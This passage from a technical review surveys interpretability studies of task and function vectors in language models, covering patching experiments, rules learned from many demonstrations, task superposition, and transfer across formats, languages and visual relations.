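Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary in-context learning on out-of-distribution prompts (kinds not used in training). Models trained with the extra loss at a suitable layer did at least as well as models trained without it. The gain was small when the researchers replaced linear functions with quadratic ones. It was much larger in modular arithmetic when the rule changed partway through the prompt, perhaps because the model had learned to discard earlier examples that no longer applied.

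They repeated the experiment with symbol sequences from two kinds of random process, hidden Markov models and probabilistic automata. The extra loss again improved both injection and ordinary in-context learning, and the advantage remained when they randomised some of the labels. These results show that holding the task in one place can help a model, but they don't favour the single-demonstration account in particular, because the loss rewards any hidden state that produces correct answers.

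### What each example contributes

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, from May 2026, tests directly whether a vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples. It uses function vectors from single prompts. The experimenters first computed the vector $v$ for the whole prompt. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the query and one example, and computed a vector $v_i$ for each example in turn. Finally, they fitted

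$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted sums closely matched the real vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting the sums recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors gave. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, the sums achieved between 82% and 112% of the accuracy of the real vectors.

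The result is good evidence for the part of the conjecture about linear combination, at least for function vectors. An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, but that alone doesn't guarantee the result, because the attention weights can change whenever the experimenter removes an example, and a single set of weights has to fit many prompts.

A control experiment counts against the other part. When the experimenters used example vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was often still 0.80–0.85, so different examples of the same task must contribute much the same thing. If the vector were a sum of particular inputs and outputs, replacing them with other words should lower the similarity more. The correct examples still fit clearly better, so the vector contains some information about them.

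The weights also don't quite match the linear theory, in which an example's weight depends only on its position. When five country–capital pairs could not attend to each other, the weights did rise steadily, from 0.16 for the first pair to 0.31 for the last. But in an ordinary run, the second pair had the largest weight, at 0.36, and the last had only 0.18.

The weights also depend on how clearly each example identifies the task. The experimenters wrote prompts for the past tense in which most pairs were ambiguous, such as let → let, which could also be an example of copying. Others, such as make → made, were clear. When three of a prompt's ten examples were clear, those three received 32% of the attention the heads gave to examples if the examples could not attend to each other, and 61% if they could. This differs from theories based on regression, in which attention usually favours examples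 whose inputs resemble the query.

The paper also proves a result closer to this behaviour, for a small model that has softmax attention with nonlinear networks before and after it. The model has to tell apart two tasks whose outputs are 1 or −1. In the best solution, every clear example contributes a vector that depends on the task but not on the example's own input and output. The model gives no attention to ambiguous examples if a clear one is present. The sum of these vectors is then a label for the task and contains no representative input or output.

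This model has only two possible tasks, so it is about as far from a language model as the linear one is, but it leads to a different view of the two-way failures. If vectors are labels, "swap the case" could have its own label, just as "make it upper case" does, and rank would not be an obstacle. Llama-7B swaps case perfectly with ten demonstrations, so it can recognise and do the task. It is unclear whether the model ever represents the swap at a single arrow in a form that does not depend on the letter just before the arrow.

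## Tasks that one vector does not capture

A model can do several tasks, including swapping case, from demonstrations but not from a single extracted vector. Single vectors also tend to fail when no one demonstration is enough to identify the rule, and when different parts of the answer require different operations. In both situations, copying hidden states from several tokens has worked better than copying only the last separator's hidden state.

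### Rules that take several demonstrations

In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), Zheng, Ma and colleagues compared two kinds of task in LLaMA-7B. They extended the work to other models in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026).

A *knowledge task* requires something the model probably learned in training, such as a country's capital. The prompt might be "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is", with "is" as the separator. In a *categorisation task*, only the demonstrations define the rule. In the main example, the inputs are strings of one to ten characters. The right answer is 0 for strings with fewer than six characters and 1 for the rest, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is".

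One demonstration raises accuracy on capitals from zero to 70%, and more add little. Accuracy on string length passes 80% only with more than seven demonstrations. This is unsurprising, because "cat is 0" and "monkeys is 1" are consistent with a length cutoff anywhere between three and seven letters, and with many rules unrelated to length.

Zheng and colleagues ran two patching tests, using four demonstrations for knowledge tasks and eight for most categorisation tasks:

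1. They copied the hidden state at the last "is" into a zero-shot prompt, as Hendel and colleagues did. They call this state the *global task vector*.
2. They wrote a second prompt with the same number of demonstrations but with different inputs and random answers, such as "table is 1. ox is 1. giraffe is 0. dog is". They then overwrote the state at each demonstration's answer token with the state at the matching answer token of the real prompt. They call these states *local task vectors*. The last "is" keeps its own state, so it has to get the rule by attending to the copied ones.

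Both tests work for capitals, but at different depths. Local vectors work best in layers 6–10 of the model's 32, and the global vector in layers 12–15. On string length, the global vector leaves accuracy near 50%, while local vectors from the middle layers restore part of what the demonstrations achieve. These are the best accuracies for LLaMA-7B, taking the higher of two versions of each vector (from a single prompt or averaged over many):

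| Task | Demonstrations | Global vector | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, only the letters a and b | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| String length, any letters | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Whether a digit is at least 5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Whether y ≥ x for a point (x, y), 16 demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Country to capital | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Antonyms | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
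| Person to religion | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Local vectors do better than the global vector on all the categorisation tasks in the table, but by only two to nine points. On string length, they achieve about half of the improvement over guessing that demonstrations provide. The largest gap in the table is on a knowledge task, naming a person's religion, where the theory does not predict that the global vector will fail.

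The ranking also changes with the model. In Vicuna-7B, with eight demonstrations of the task about points, the global vector scores 0.80, while the local vectors and the real demonstrations each score 0.57. The results are more consistent in two newer models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where local vectors lead by 7 to 10 points in eight of ten categorisation comparisons.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues concluded that task vectors "do not exist" in tasks whose rule depends on several demonstrations. In the 2026 version, they say more cautiously that neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models, and that their division between knowledge and categorisation is not a complete classification.

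The two tests differ in their prompts as well as in the position of the vectors. The zero-shot prompt contains no labels, while the prompt with random answers contains eight, each 0 or 1. When the global vector fails, the model often answers with neither 0 nor 1, which counts as wrong. A score near 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is guessing. For example, a model that gave a valid label for 80% of the strings and scored 56% overall would be right on 70% of the strings it labelled. Putting the global vector into the prompt with random answers would make the comparison fairer, as would comparing only the probabilities of the two labels, which Kwon and colleagues do.

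### Whether local vectors merge

Zheng and colleagues explain their results as follows. The model first gathers the content of each demonstration at that demonstration's answer token. On knowledge tasks, these local vectors become more alike in later layers and merge into one vector at the last separator. On categorisation tasks, each vector contains different evidence about the boundary between categories, so the vectors stay separate, and averaging them would lose information.

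For capitals, the local vectors work best at earlier layers than the global one, which fits this account. The experimenters also set the answer tokens' hidden states to zero. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased every answer token, but accuracy on string length fell a little with each one. This also fits the account, but deleting whole demonstrations from the prompt should have much the same effect, because one country and its capital are nearly enough to identify the task, while one string and its length are not. The experiment shows where the information is, but not how the model combines it.

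Another of their results is the opposite of what the account predicts. If local vectors are interchangeable on knowledge tasks and complementary on categorisation tasks, replacing each vector with their average should do less harm on knowledge tasks. Yet in LLaMA-7B the averaged vector scored 0.00 on all five knowledge tasks, while on strings of a's and b's it scored 0.66, the same as the separate vectors. Perhaps, in the capitals task, the states at "Beijing" and "Tokyo" still contain those cities, and an average of several cities is useless to the later layers. The merging may also happen only at the last separator.

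In the early layers, the answer tokens' states encode both the label and the length of the string. Zheng and colleagues found the ten directions that best predict length and deleted them from those states. This badly damaged accuracy in an early layer but made little difference from about layer 13. They conclude that by then the states contain a more abstract version of the rule. Alternatively, the last separator may already have received the necessary information, since local vectors work best in layers 6–10. Their saliency scores count somewhat against this explanation, because at layer 14 the answer still depends on attention from the last "is" to the answer tokens.

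### A much larger set of tasks

In a 2026 ACL student workshop paper, Tikhonov and colleagues built their 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs that an OpenAI model wrote. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, kept only instructions that have checkable outputs and allow at least 30 different inputs. "What is the largest city on this continent?" fails because there are too few continents. For each remaining instruction, one of two Qwen models wrote new input–output pairs.

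The experiments used Llama-3-8B with seven demonstrations. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for correctness, and separately for format (whether it was the right kind of answer).

On a sample of 1,000 tasks, vectors worked best at layer 15, roughly halfway through the model, but average correctness there was still under 3 out of 10. Tasks that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" improved sharply at that layer, while the choice of layer made hardly any difference for "edit" and "describe". Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often conveys what kind of answer to give but not how to find the right one.

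A single vector sometimes works for tasks with long answers. With the vector for translation into French, the model translated a whole sentence about a dystopian novel. But when the task was to label each of "Banana, Pen, Shark" with its type, the model only repeated the three words in various orders, and when asked for parts of speech it repeated the sentence. The difference may be that once a translation begins with "Ce livre", those words make more French likely even if the vector no longer has any effect, while a list of labels needs new information after every item.

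### Separate vectors for separate parts

Tikhonov and colleagues consider two explanations for the failures. Everything the model needs might be in the vector but obscured by noise, or part of it might be somewhere else. To find out, they wrote descriptions of cars for the model to convert into a structured record. From a paragraph about a red Rolls-Royce for sale in Sydney, the model should produce

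`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

Suppose the last demonstration is about a green car in Berlin. The experimenters save the layer-15 state at each token of that demonstration's record. In the zero-shot run, when the model reaches the punctuation between `color` and its value, they overwrite that token's state with the one saved at the same place in the green car's record. The model continues with "red". Just before the city, they overwrite the current token's state with the one that preceded "Berlin", and the model begins to write "Sydney".

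They repeated this with 100 pairs of descriptions and measured the average probability of the correct next token:

| Next token | No injection | One vector, at the arrow | Matching vector at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
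| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence, because those words are the same in every record and the copied state could contain just the next word. The other three rows are much better evidence. For example, the state saved before "green" makes "red" more likely, so it must contain something like "give the color" that the later layers can apply to a different car.

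The single vector has almost no effect on any of these tokens, which is suspicious. In the one example that the paper plots token by token, overwriting the arrow's state did not even produce the opening bracket, which comes directly after the arrow. Layer 15 was the best layer on average across tasks, but it may be a poor choice for this one. The experimenters also supply the order of the parts by choosing which state to insert at each step. The experiment therefore shows that vectors for the parts exist, but it does not rule out that the model also represents the whole.

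Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested the same idea on more tasks and models. In one task, the model must give the antonym of the first item and the maker of the second, so the answer to "opponent, iDisk" is "ally, Apple". A vector from the colon before the answer restored only the antonym. They then copied the state at the comma in a demonstrated answer to the comma in the zero-shot answer. This raised average accuracy on the next part to between 20% and 46% in six Gemma and Qwen models, while copying the colon's state to the comma gave less than 1%. The comma's state had almost no effect on accuracy for parts after the next one.

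On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, a single vector at the colon supported the entire answer, so a long answer alone does not cause this failure. As with translation, the words already written may help, because one finished antonym suggests that the next word should be an antonym too.

The scores with matching commas are still lower than when each part is a separate task, and Li, Campbell and colleagues suspect that the information is divided between the colon and the commas. The colon's vector for finding an antonym differs slightly depending on whether other subtasks follow, so it may contain some information about them, but the different vocabulary of the prompts could also explain the difference.

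Subtasks don't always need separate tokens. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used two-step tasks with a single answer, such as finding an antonym and capitalising it ("fast" becomes "Slow"). They averaged the last token's state over prompts that demonstrate the combined task, then patched this vector into zero-shot prompts for each step alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 92% of the improvement that demonstrations bring on antonyms, but only 24% on capitalising. The average over both steps of six tasks was 66%.

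Here the two steps seem to happen at different depths. When Yang, Li and colleagues blocked attention to the demonstrations from a middle layer upwards, the model often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow". When they blocked it from a later layer, the model gave "Slow". A vector from one layer could therefore miss a step that the model picks up in a later layer. Their patching results don't measure this loss, because the team chose the best layer for each step separately and did not test the combined task.

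### Several tasks in one prompt

A hidden state can hold more than one task. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues gave models prompts that mix demonstrations of several tasks, and found that the models compute answers to more than one of them at once, which they call *task superposition*.

One prompt contains 80 sums in random order, with a quarter of the answers in digits and a quarter each in English, French and Spanish words. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gives a probability of 0.52 to "174", even though only a quarter of the examples use digits, and between 0.11 and 0.22 to the answer in each of the three languages. A small model trained on one task at a time also divided its probability between tasks, and did so about equally when half the examples came from each of two tasks.

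Prompts that mix examples of different tasks also produce mixed vectors. In Llama-3 8B, the researchers extracted vectors from pure and mixed prompts and projected them onto two axes chosen to separate the tasks. With examples of two tasks, the mixed vectors lay roughly on the line between the pure ones, and their position depended on the proportion of examples from each task. With equal numbers of examples of three tasks, they lay near the middle of the three pure ones.

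They then made the mixture themselves. For the tasks of copying the first number of a pair and copying the second, they injected

$$v = \lambda\, v_{\text{first}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{second}}$$

into zero-shot prompts and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The model gave some probability to both answers, and the balance shifted with $\lambda$. But the weighted average is an imperfect substitute for a mixed prompt. It makes irrelevant answers more likely, and the probabilities follow $\lambda$ less closely than they follow the proportions of examples in a real prompt. When the tasks were writing numbers in German and in Italian, the irrelevant answers together took a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers usually still ranked highest.

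In a mixed prompt, the tasks are alternatives for the same answer, and a weighted average of their vectors is a sensible way for one hidden state to represent how plausible each task is. The record of a car requires every value, each in its correct position. Averaging the vectors for colour and city and injecting the result before the first value would, at best, make both "red" and "Sydney" likely at that point, but it wouldn't make the model write one and then the other.

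Superposition also usually ends after the first token of the answer. The model then continues with a single task, since a number that begins with a French word will presumably continue in French. In the car example, however, the model has to change tasks during the answer.

Categorising strings by length involves one task and one short answer, but the rule depends on evidence from many demonstrations. Averaging across demonstrations would be harmless if each one contributed an estimate of the length boundary, but not if the model needs to know which string had which label. Two-way mappings raise a similar problem, because a blend of the two mapping directions doesn't show which one a query needs.

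### Whether the fault lies in the vector or the test

A vector can fail a patching test even when the hidden state contains the task, although failure is usually taken to mean that the task is absent. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or put the vector in the wrong place. The later layers may also depend on information that the patch overwrote, or on information from a second token.

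Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, show that a hidden state can contain information about the task without determining which task the model performs. A simple classifier could identify the task from the state at the last token of the demonstrations with 100% accuracy, but replacing that state with one from another task never made Llama-3.2-3B switch tasks, in any of its 28 layers. Replacing the states at all the demonstrations' output tokens in layer 8 made the model convert words to upper case instead of repeating them 94% of the time. That was one of the best pairs of tasks, and the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%.

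Despite its title, the paper is weak evidence against ordinary task vectors. Cheng and Zhang patched the last demonstration token and the first query token, not the final separator, and they left the demonstrations of the competing task in the prompt. Setting the last demonstration token's state to zero didn't reduce accuracy, so the other demonstrations were enough without it. A failed replacement there shows that the token is redundant, but it could still contain the whole task.

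Where the state is inserted also matters. Li, Campbell and colleagues could read the task almost perfectly from the hidden states at tokens such as "Q", "A" and the line break between them, even among tasks with the same vocabulary. Copying most of these states to the same tokens in a zero-shot prompt had almost no effect. But copying the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks.

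Li, Campbell and colleagues also found tasks on which vectors fail the standard test. In all three Gemma models, vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy from demonstrations when the task was to count the colours or fruits among three words. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one layer might overwrite. But in Qwen models, vectors also failed at translating English words into French and picking the first of five words, neither of which requires counting.

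The results from *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* suggest that some failures come from intervening in too few places. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues start from an exact identity. Let $u'$ be what an attention head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations. Its actual output is

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head collects from the demonstrations. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the demonstrations, then $w$ is 0.6. A function vector adds something like $b$ but leaves the rest of the output at full strength, as if $w$ were 1.

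Xiong, Sinha and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over several queries, for every head and layer and for the tokens of both the query and the answer, then applied the averages in zero-shot runs. Their method did better overall than task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors on eight tasks, including mathematics problems. When they removed the intervention one place at a time, only a few places proved important, but these differed from task to task, so a method that always uses the last separator will miss some of them.

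Still, intervening in more places may not be enough for categorisation. The term $b$ depends on the query, because the query affects how much attention each demonstration receives. If the model labels a new string by comparing it with each earlier string, much as Gao and Gao describe for arbitrary labels, averaging $b$ over queries removes the result of that comparison. The last separator would then hold the answer for one string rather than a general rule, so no layer would yield a task vector there.

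One could test this by moving the boundary. Some prompts would assign the label 1 to strings of four or more characters, and others only to strings of eight or more. All of them would end with the same pseudo sample. One would then copy the last separator's state into the prompt with random answers, which still show the model which labels to use. If the labels for strings of five, six and seven characters changed with the copied state, that state would contain the boundary, and a flaw in the earlier test would explain the failures.

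## Transfer to new formats, languages and distributions

A task vector is useful only if it works beyond the prompts it came from, but researchers use "generalise" to mean several different things. One example is a vector for antonyms, extracted from English prompts that put each word after "Q:" and each answer after "A:". It might work on words that those prompts did not contain, on queries with a different wording, on multiple-choice questions, or on French words. It might also help with a task that has no vector of its own when it is combined with other vectors. Finally, if a task is unlike anything in the model's training data, the model itself has to generalise before there is any vector to extract.

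Most of the accuracies reported so far measure performance only on new inputs, because the test queries differ from the demonstrations but the rest of the prompt stays much the same.

### New inputs: sentences with a negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests whether vectors work on sentences that combine words in new ways. The sentences come from the SFU Review Corpus, and each contains "not", "no" or "n't". A negation's *scope* is the words it affects, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often". The demonstrations come from 153 training sentences, and the 1,078 test sentences contain different combinations of words.

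In one task, the model has to find the negating word. In the other, that word is already marked and the model has to find its scope, giving the answer in one of four formats. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, next to those of a simple rule:

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always "not") |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (everything from the negation on) |
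| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (the same) |
| Give the scope's last word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (the sentence's last word) |
| Label every token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% (as for copying) |

The researchers then injected function vectors and Hendel-style task vectors into zero-shot prompts, testing only sentences that the model got right with demonstrations. They left out the 0-or-1 format, which neither model could do. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at finding the negating word. Accuracy at finding the scope of the negation ranged from 0% to 50%, and task vectors did better than function vectors.

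The paper concludes that the models form a faithful vector for finding the negating word. But a vector that only made "not" more likely would also score well, because "not" is the right answer for nearly two thirds of the full test set. A separate score for sentences with "no" or "n't" would show whether the vector does more than that. The failure on scope is also hard to interpret, because copying out a phrase takes several tokens, which single vectors often handle badly, and the models rarely get the last word right even with demonstrations.

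None of these tasks requires the model to work out what a negated sentence implies, so the study tests only whether vectors help a model recognise negation in new sentences.

### New wordings

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked on other prompt templates, but less well. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a larger test with 12 tasks, six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and eight templates per task. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Each vector was the average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them. Nadaf added each vector to prompts in the template it came from and in the other seven.

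Changing the template made little difference. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% with the original template and 74.4% with the others, and accuracy on plurals was 84.5% and 88.7%. The largest drop was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Vectors that failed on other templates had usually worked poorly on their original template too.

However, every template contains a word that identifies the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector may only have to get the model to do what the prompt already specifies. Consistent with this, vectors worked best on the tasks that the models did best zero-shot. Todd and colleagues' templates, such as "x: … f(x): …", did not identify the task, which may be why their vectors lost more accuracy.

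Nadaf also tested whether vectors from different templates transfer better when they point in similar directions. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two vectors explains at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects without pointing in similar directions.

### New question types and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examined a bigger change of format, from open-ended questions to multiple choice. It tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion) on seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared in 50 open-ended English prompts, 50 open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and 50 English multiple-choice prompts, for a total of 1,050.

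They selected heads for function vectors by Todd and colleagues' causal score, averaged over all the formats. They also built *concept vectors* from heads selected by *representational similarity analysis*, which works as follows:

1. Record a head's output $u_i$ at the last token of every prompt $i$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Give each pair a 1 if both prompts show the same concept, whatever their format, and a 0 otherwise.
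4. Compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists.

The score of a head is therefore

$$\rho\big(\cos(u_i, u_k),\; \mathbf{1}[\,c_i = c_k\,]\big)$$

taken over all pairs of prompts $i$ and $k$, where $c_i$ is the concept in prompt $i$. A head scores highly if its outputs for antonyms resemble each other across formats and differ from its outputs for plurals. The sum of the top heads' outputs is the concept vector.

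In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors cluster by format. Vectors for different concepts within one question type have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly orthogonal. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate cluster when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors cluster mainly by concept, though they contain some information about the format.

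The two methods select almost entirely different heads:

| Heads in each set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The table shows the number of heads that appear in both sets. The top heads do not overlap, but the two scores are related. The two sets of 100 share 28 heads, while two random sets of that size would share about ten, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads.

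### Which vector steers better

To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two of English-to-French translation and a query. Without intervention, the model tends to translate. They added a vector for the first concept at the last token and measured how much more likely the right answer became. These are the tokens that gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B for the query "salty":

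| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The bracket is the start of a multiple-choice answer.

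This is a single query, but the averages show a similar pattern. Function vectors gave the larger gains when they came from open-ended English prompts, which match the test, but often lost much of this effect when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors gave smaller gains that depended less on the format. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they aren't tied to English words.

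But concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, and cannot replace the demonstrations. Their greater stability across formats is therefore little help to someone who wants a task vector in the original sense.

### Why a cause need not be format-free

A head's causal score measures how much it raises the probability of the right answer, so a head can score highly even if its output also carries information about the format. Often the output has to carry that information, because the right next token might be "sweet" in one prompt, the start of "doux" in another and a letter in a third. A head that helps to produce the answer therefore can't always have the same effect. Representational similarity analysis measures how consistent a head's output is for each concept, but not whether any later layer uses that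 output.

Low similarity also doesn't rule out a shared component. Suppose that a head's output for concept $c$ in format $f$ is

$$u_{c,f} = 3\,s_f + t_c$$

where all the vectors $s_f$ and $t_c$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Two concepts in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and the same concept in two formats has one of 1/10. These values are close to those for function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B, yet the part $t_c$ is identical in every format, and later layers could read it. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation of the concept should show up in the cosine similarity. In this example, the large format component mostly hides it. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the outputs would be a fairer test.

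Their own results suggest that function vectors do contain something like $t_c$. The French vector promotes French *antonyms*, not just any French words. They also saved head outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into prompts that had a different format and broken demonstrations. The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 from French to English and by 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English, but by only 0.01–0.02 in the two tests from open-ended to multiple choice. In all six tests, the five strongest heads included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

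The function of the concept-vector heads is unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect a concept and pass it to the heads that act on it, or might belong to a separate backup mechanism.

### Demonstrations and written instructions

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" can also present a task, without any examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from such instructions. A large Llama model wrote the instructions for about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Since an instruction has no labels to shuffle, they scored each head by how much it helped the model do the task after an uninformative text. That text was a random token sequence, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task, each about as probable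 to the model as the real instruction.

In the best models, adding vectors derived from short instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Short instructions can therefore produce usable vectors, as examples can, but the two kinds of vector come mostly from different attention heads. Among the top 20 heads for each kind, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even four is about ten times the number expected by chance, so the mechanisms overlap somewhat.

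Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which Davidson and colleagues interpret as evidence that the two contain complementary information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors by combining the heads selected for one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, with activations from the other. Heads selected for instructions usually worked better with activations from demonstrations than the reverse. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is more basic to these models than following instructions, and that following instructions uses heads that play only a minor role in learning from examples.

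Instruction vectors work better in models further trained to follow instructions. In the OLMo-2 family, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on human preferences, but hardly changed after the final round of reinforcement learning. Vectors from the fully trained models worked almost as well in three of the base models as in the models they came from. In the Llama-3.2 base models, they had little effect or slightly worsened performance. So some base models can use a vector that they don't readily form from an instruction.

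### New languages

Transfer between languages can mean applying the same task to input in another language, such as classifying Russian sentences with a vector extracted from English ones. In translation, the output language is part of the task, so the vector needs to encode it too.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, tested the first kind. The model has to name the emotions in a sentence, choosing from joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. They extracted function vectors from five demonstrations in one language and tested them in five. The measure is macro-F1, which balances missed labels against false ones and averages over the emotions. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B with an instruction that lists the possible labels:

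| Language of the test | No vector | Vector from same language | Vectors from other languages | Five demonstrations, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 | 66.6 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 | 64.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 | 54.1 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.4 | 71.6 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7–72.4 | 73.9 |

The source language makes very little difference. The vectors still perform much worse than demonstrations in every language except Russian. The comparison isn't quite even, because Xue and colleagues score only the first generated token when the prompt has no demonstrations, so an answer for a sentence with two emotions can't get full credit.

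In another test, the instruction also included irrelevant labels, such as colours and nations. Scores fell to between 0 and 8 without a vector and recovered to between 36 and 65 with one. The improvement is large, but much of it may come from making the model answer with an emotion instead of an irrelevant label like "yellow", which doesn't require it to recognise the right emotion.

Task vectors from different languages have cosine similarities of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen3-8B. Xue and colleagues take this as support for a shared representation of the task. This support is weaker than it appears, because Opiełka and colleagues found similarities of about 0.90 between function vectors for different concepts in the same format. Comparing these vectors with one for another task in the same prompt layout would help show whether the similarity is specific to the task.

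Adding vectors to prompts that already contain demonstrations improved the score in 21 of the 25 language combinations. The gains ranged from under one point to 13.9 points, and the losses were all under two points.

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted translation vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German or English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested the vectors on 120 English words and found that the correct translation ranked higher among all possible next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Between six and eight of the top ten attention heads were the same for every translation direction. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden states made translations worse in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks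 by only one or two points.

A better rank does not necessarily mean a correct answer, since a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the top prediction. Gains in probability can also differ widely between languages. In one example from Llama-3.2-3B, the Spanish word for "password" gained 21 percentage points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words gained about half a point each.

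The vectors seem to encode the instruction to translate more reliably than the target language. Opiełka and colleagues similarly found that, in their larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more likely by almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. This helps when studying what languages share, but getting a French translation also requires the vector or the prompt to specify French.

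### Combining vectors for new visual relations

Todd and colleagues added and subtracted task vectors, which worked for some word tasks but not for others. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, using two models that process images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each synthetic image shows six objects. The prompt names one of them, and the model has to name the object in a given relation to it, such as above it or to its left.

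They extracted a function vector for each relation from prompts with four example images, then trained it further on 1,000 labelled examples while keeping the model fixed. They tested on ten objects that had not appeared in training. In Qwen3-VL, the trained vectors scored 72.2%, compared with 23.3% for the original vectors and 21.3% for four demonstrations. The trained vectors therefore do not depend on the particular objects used in training. In OpenFlamingo, all three scores were below 14%.

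To test new combinations, they used diagonal relations such as above-left, for which they had no vectors. A single example pair, with reference object $x_1$ and correct answer $y_1$, determines how to mix the four basic vectors $v_t$:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

The vectors for "above" and "left of" get most of the weight if injecting them makes the correct answer likely in the example. The weighted mixture scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, where four demonstrations scored 28.7%, and 16.8% in OpenFlamingo, where four demonstrations scored 8.1%.

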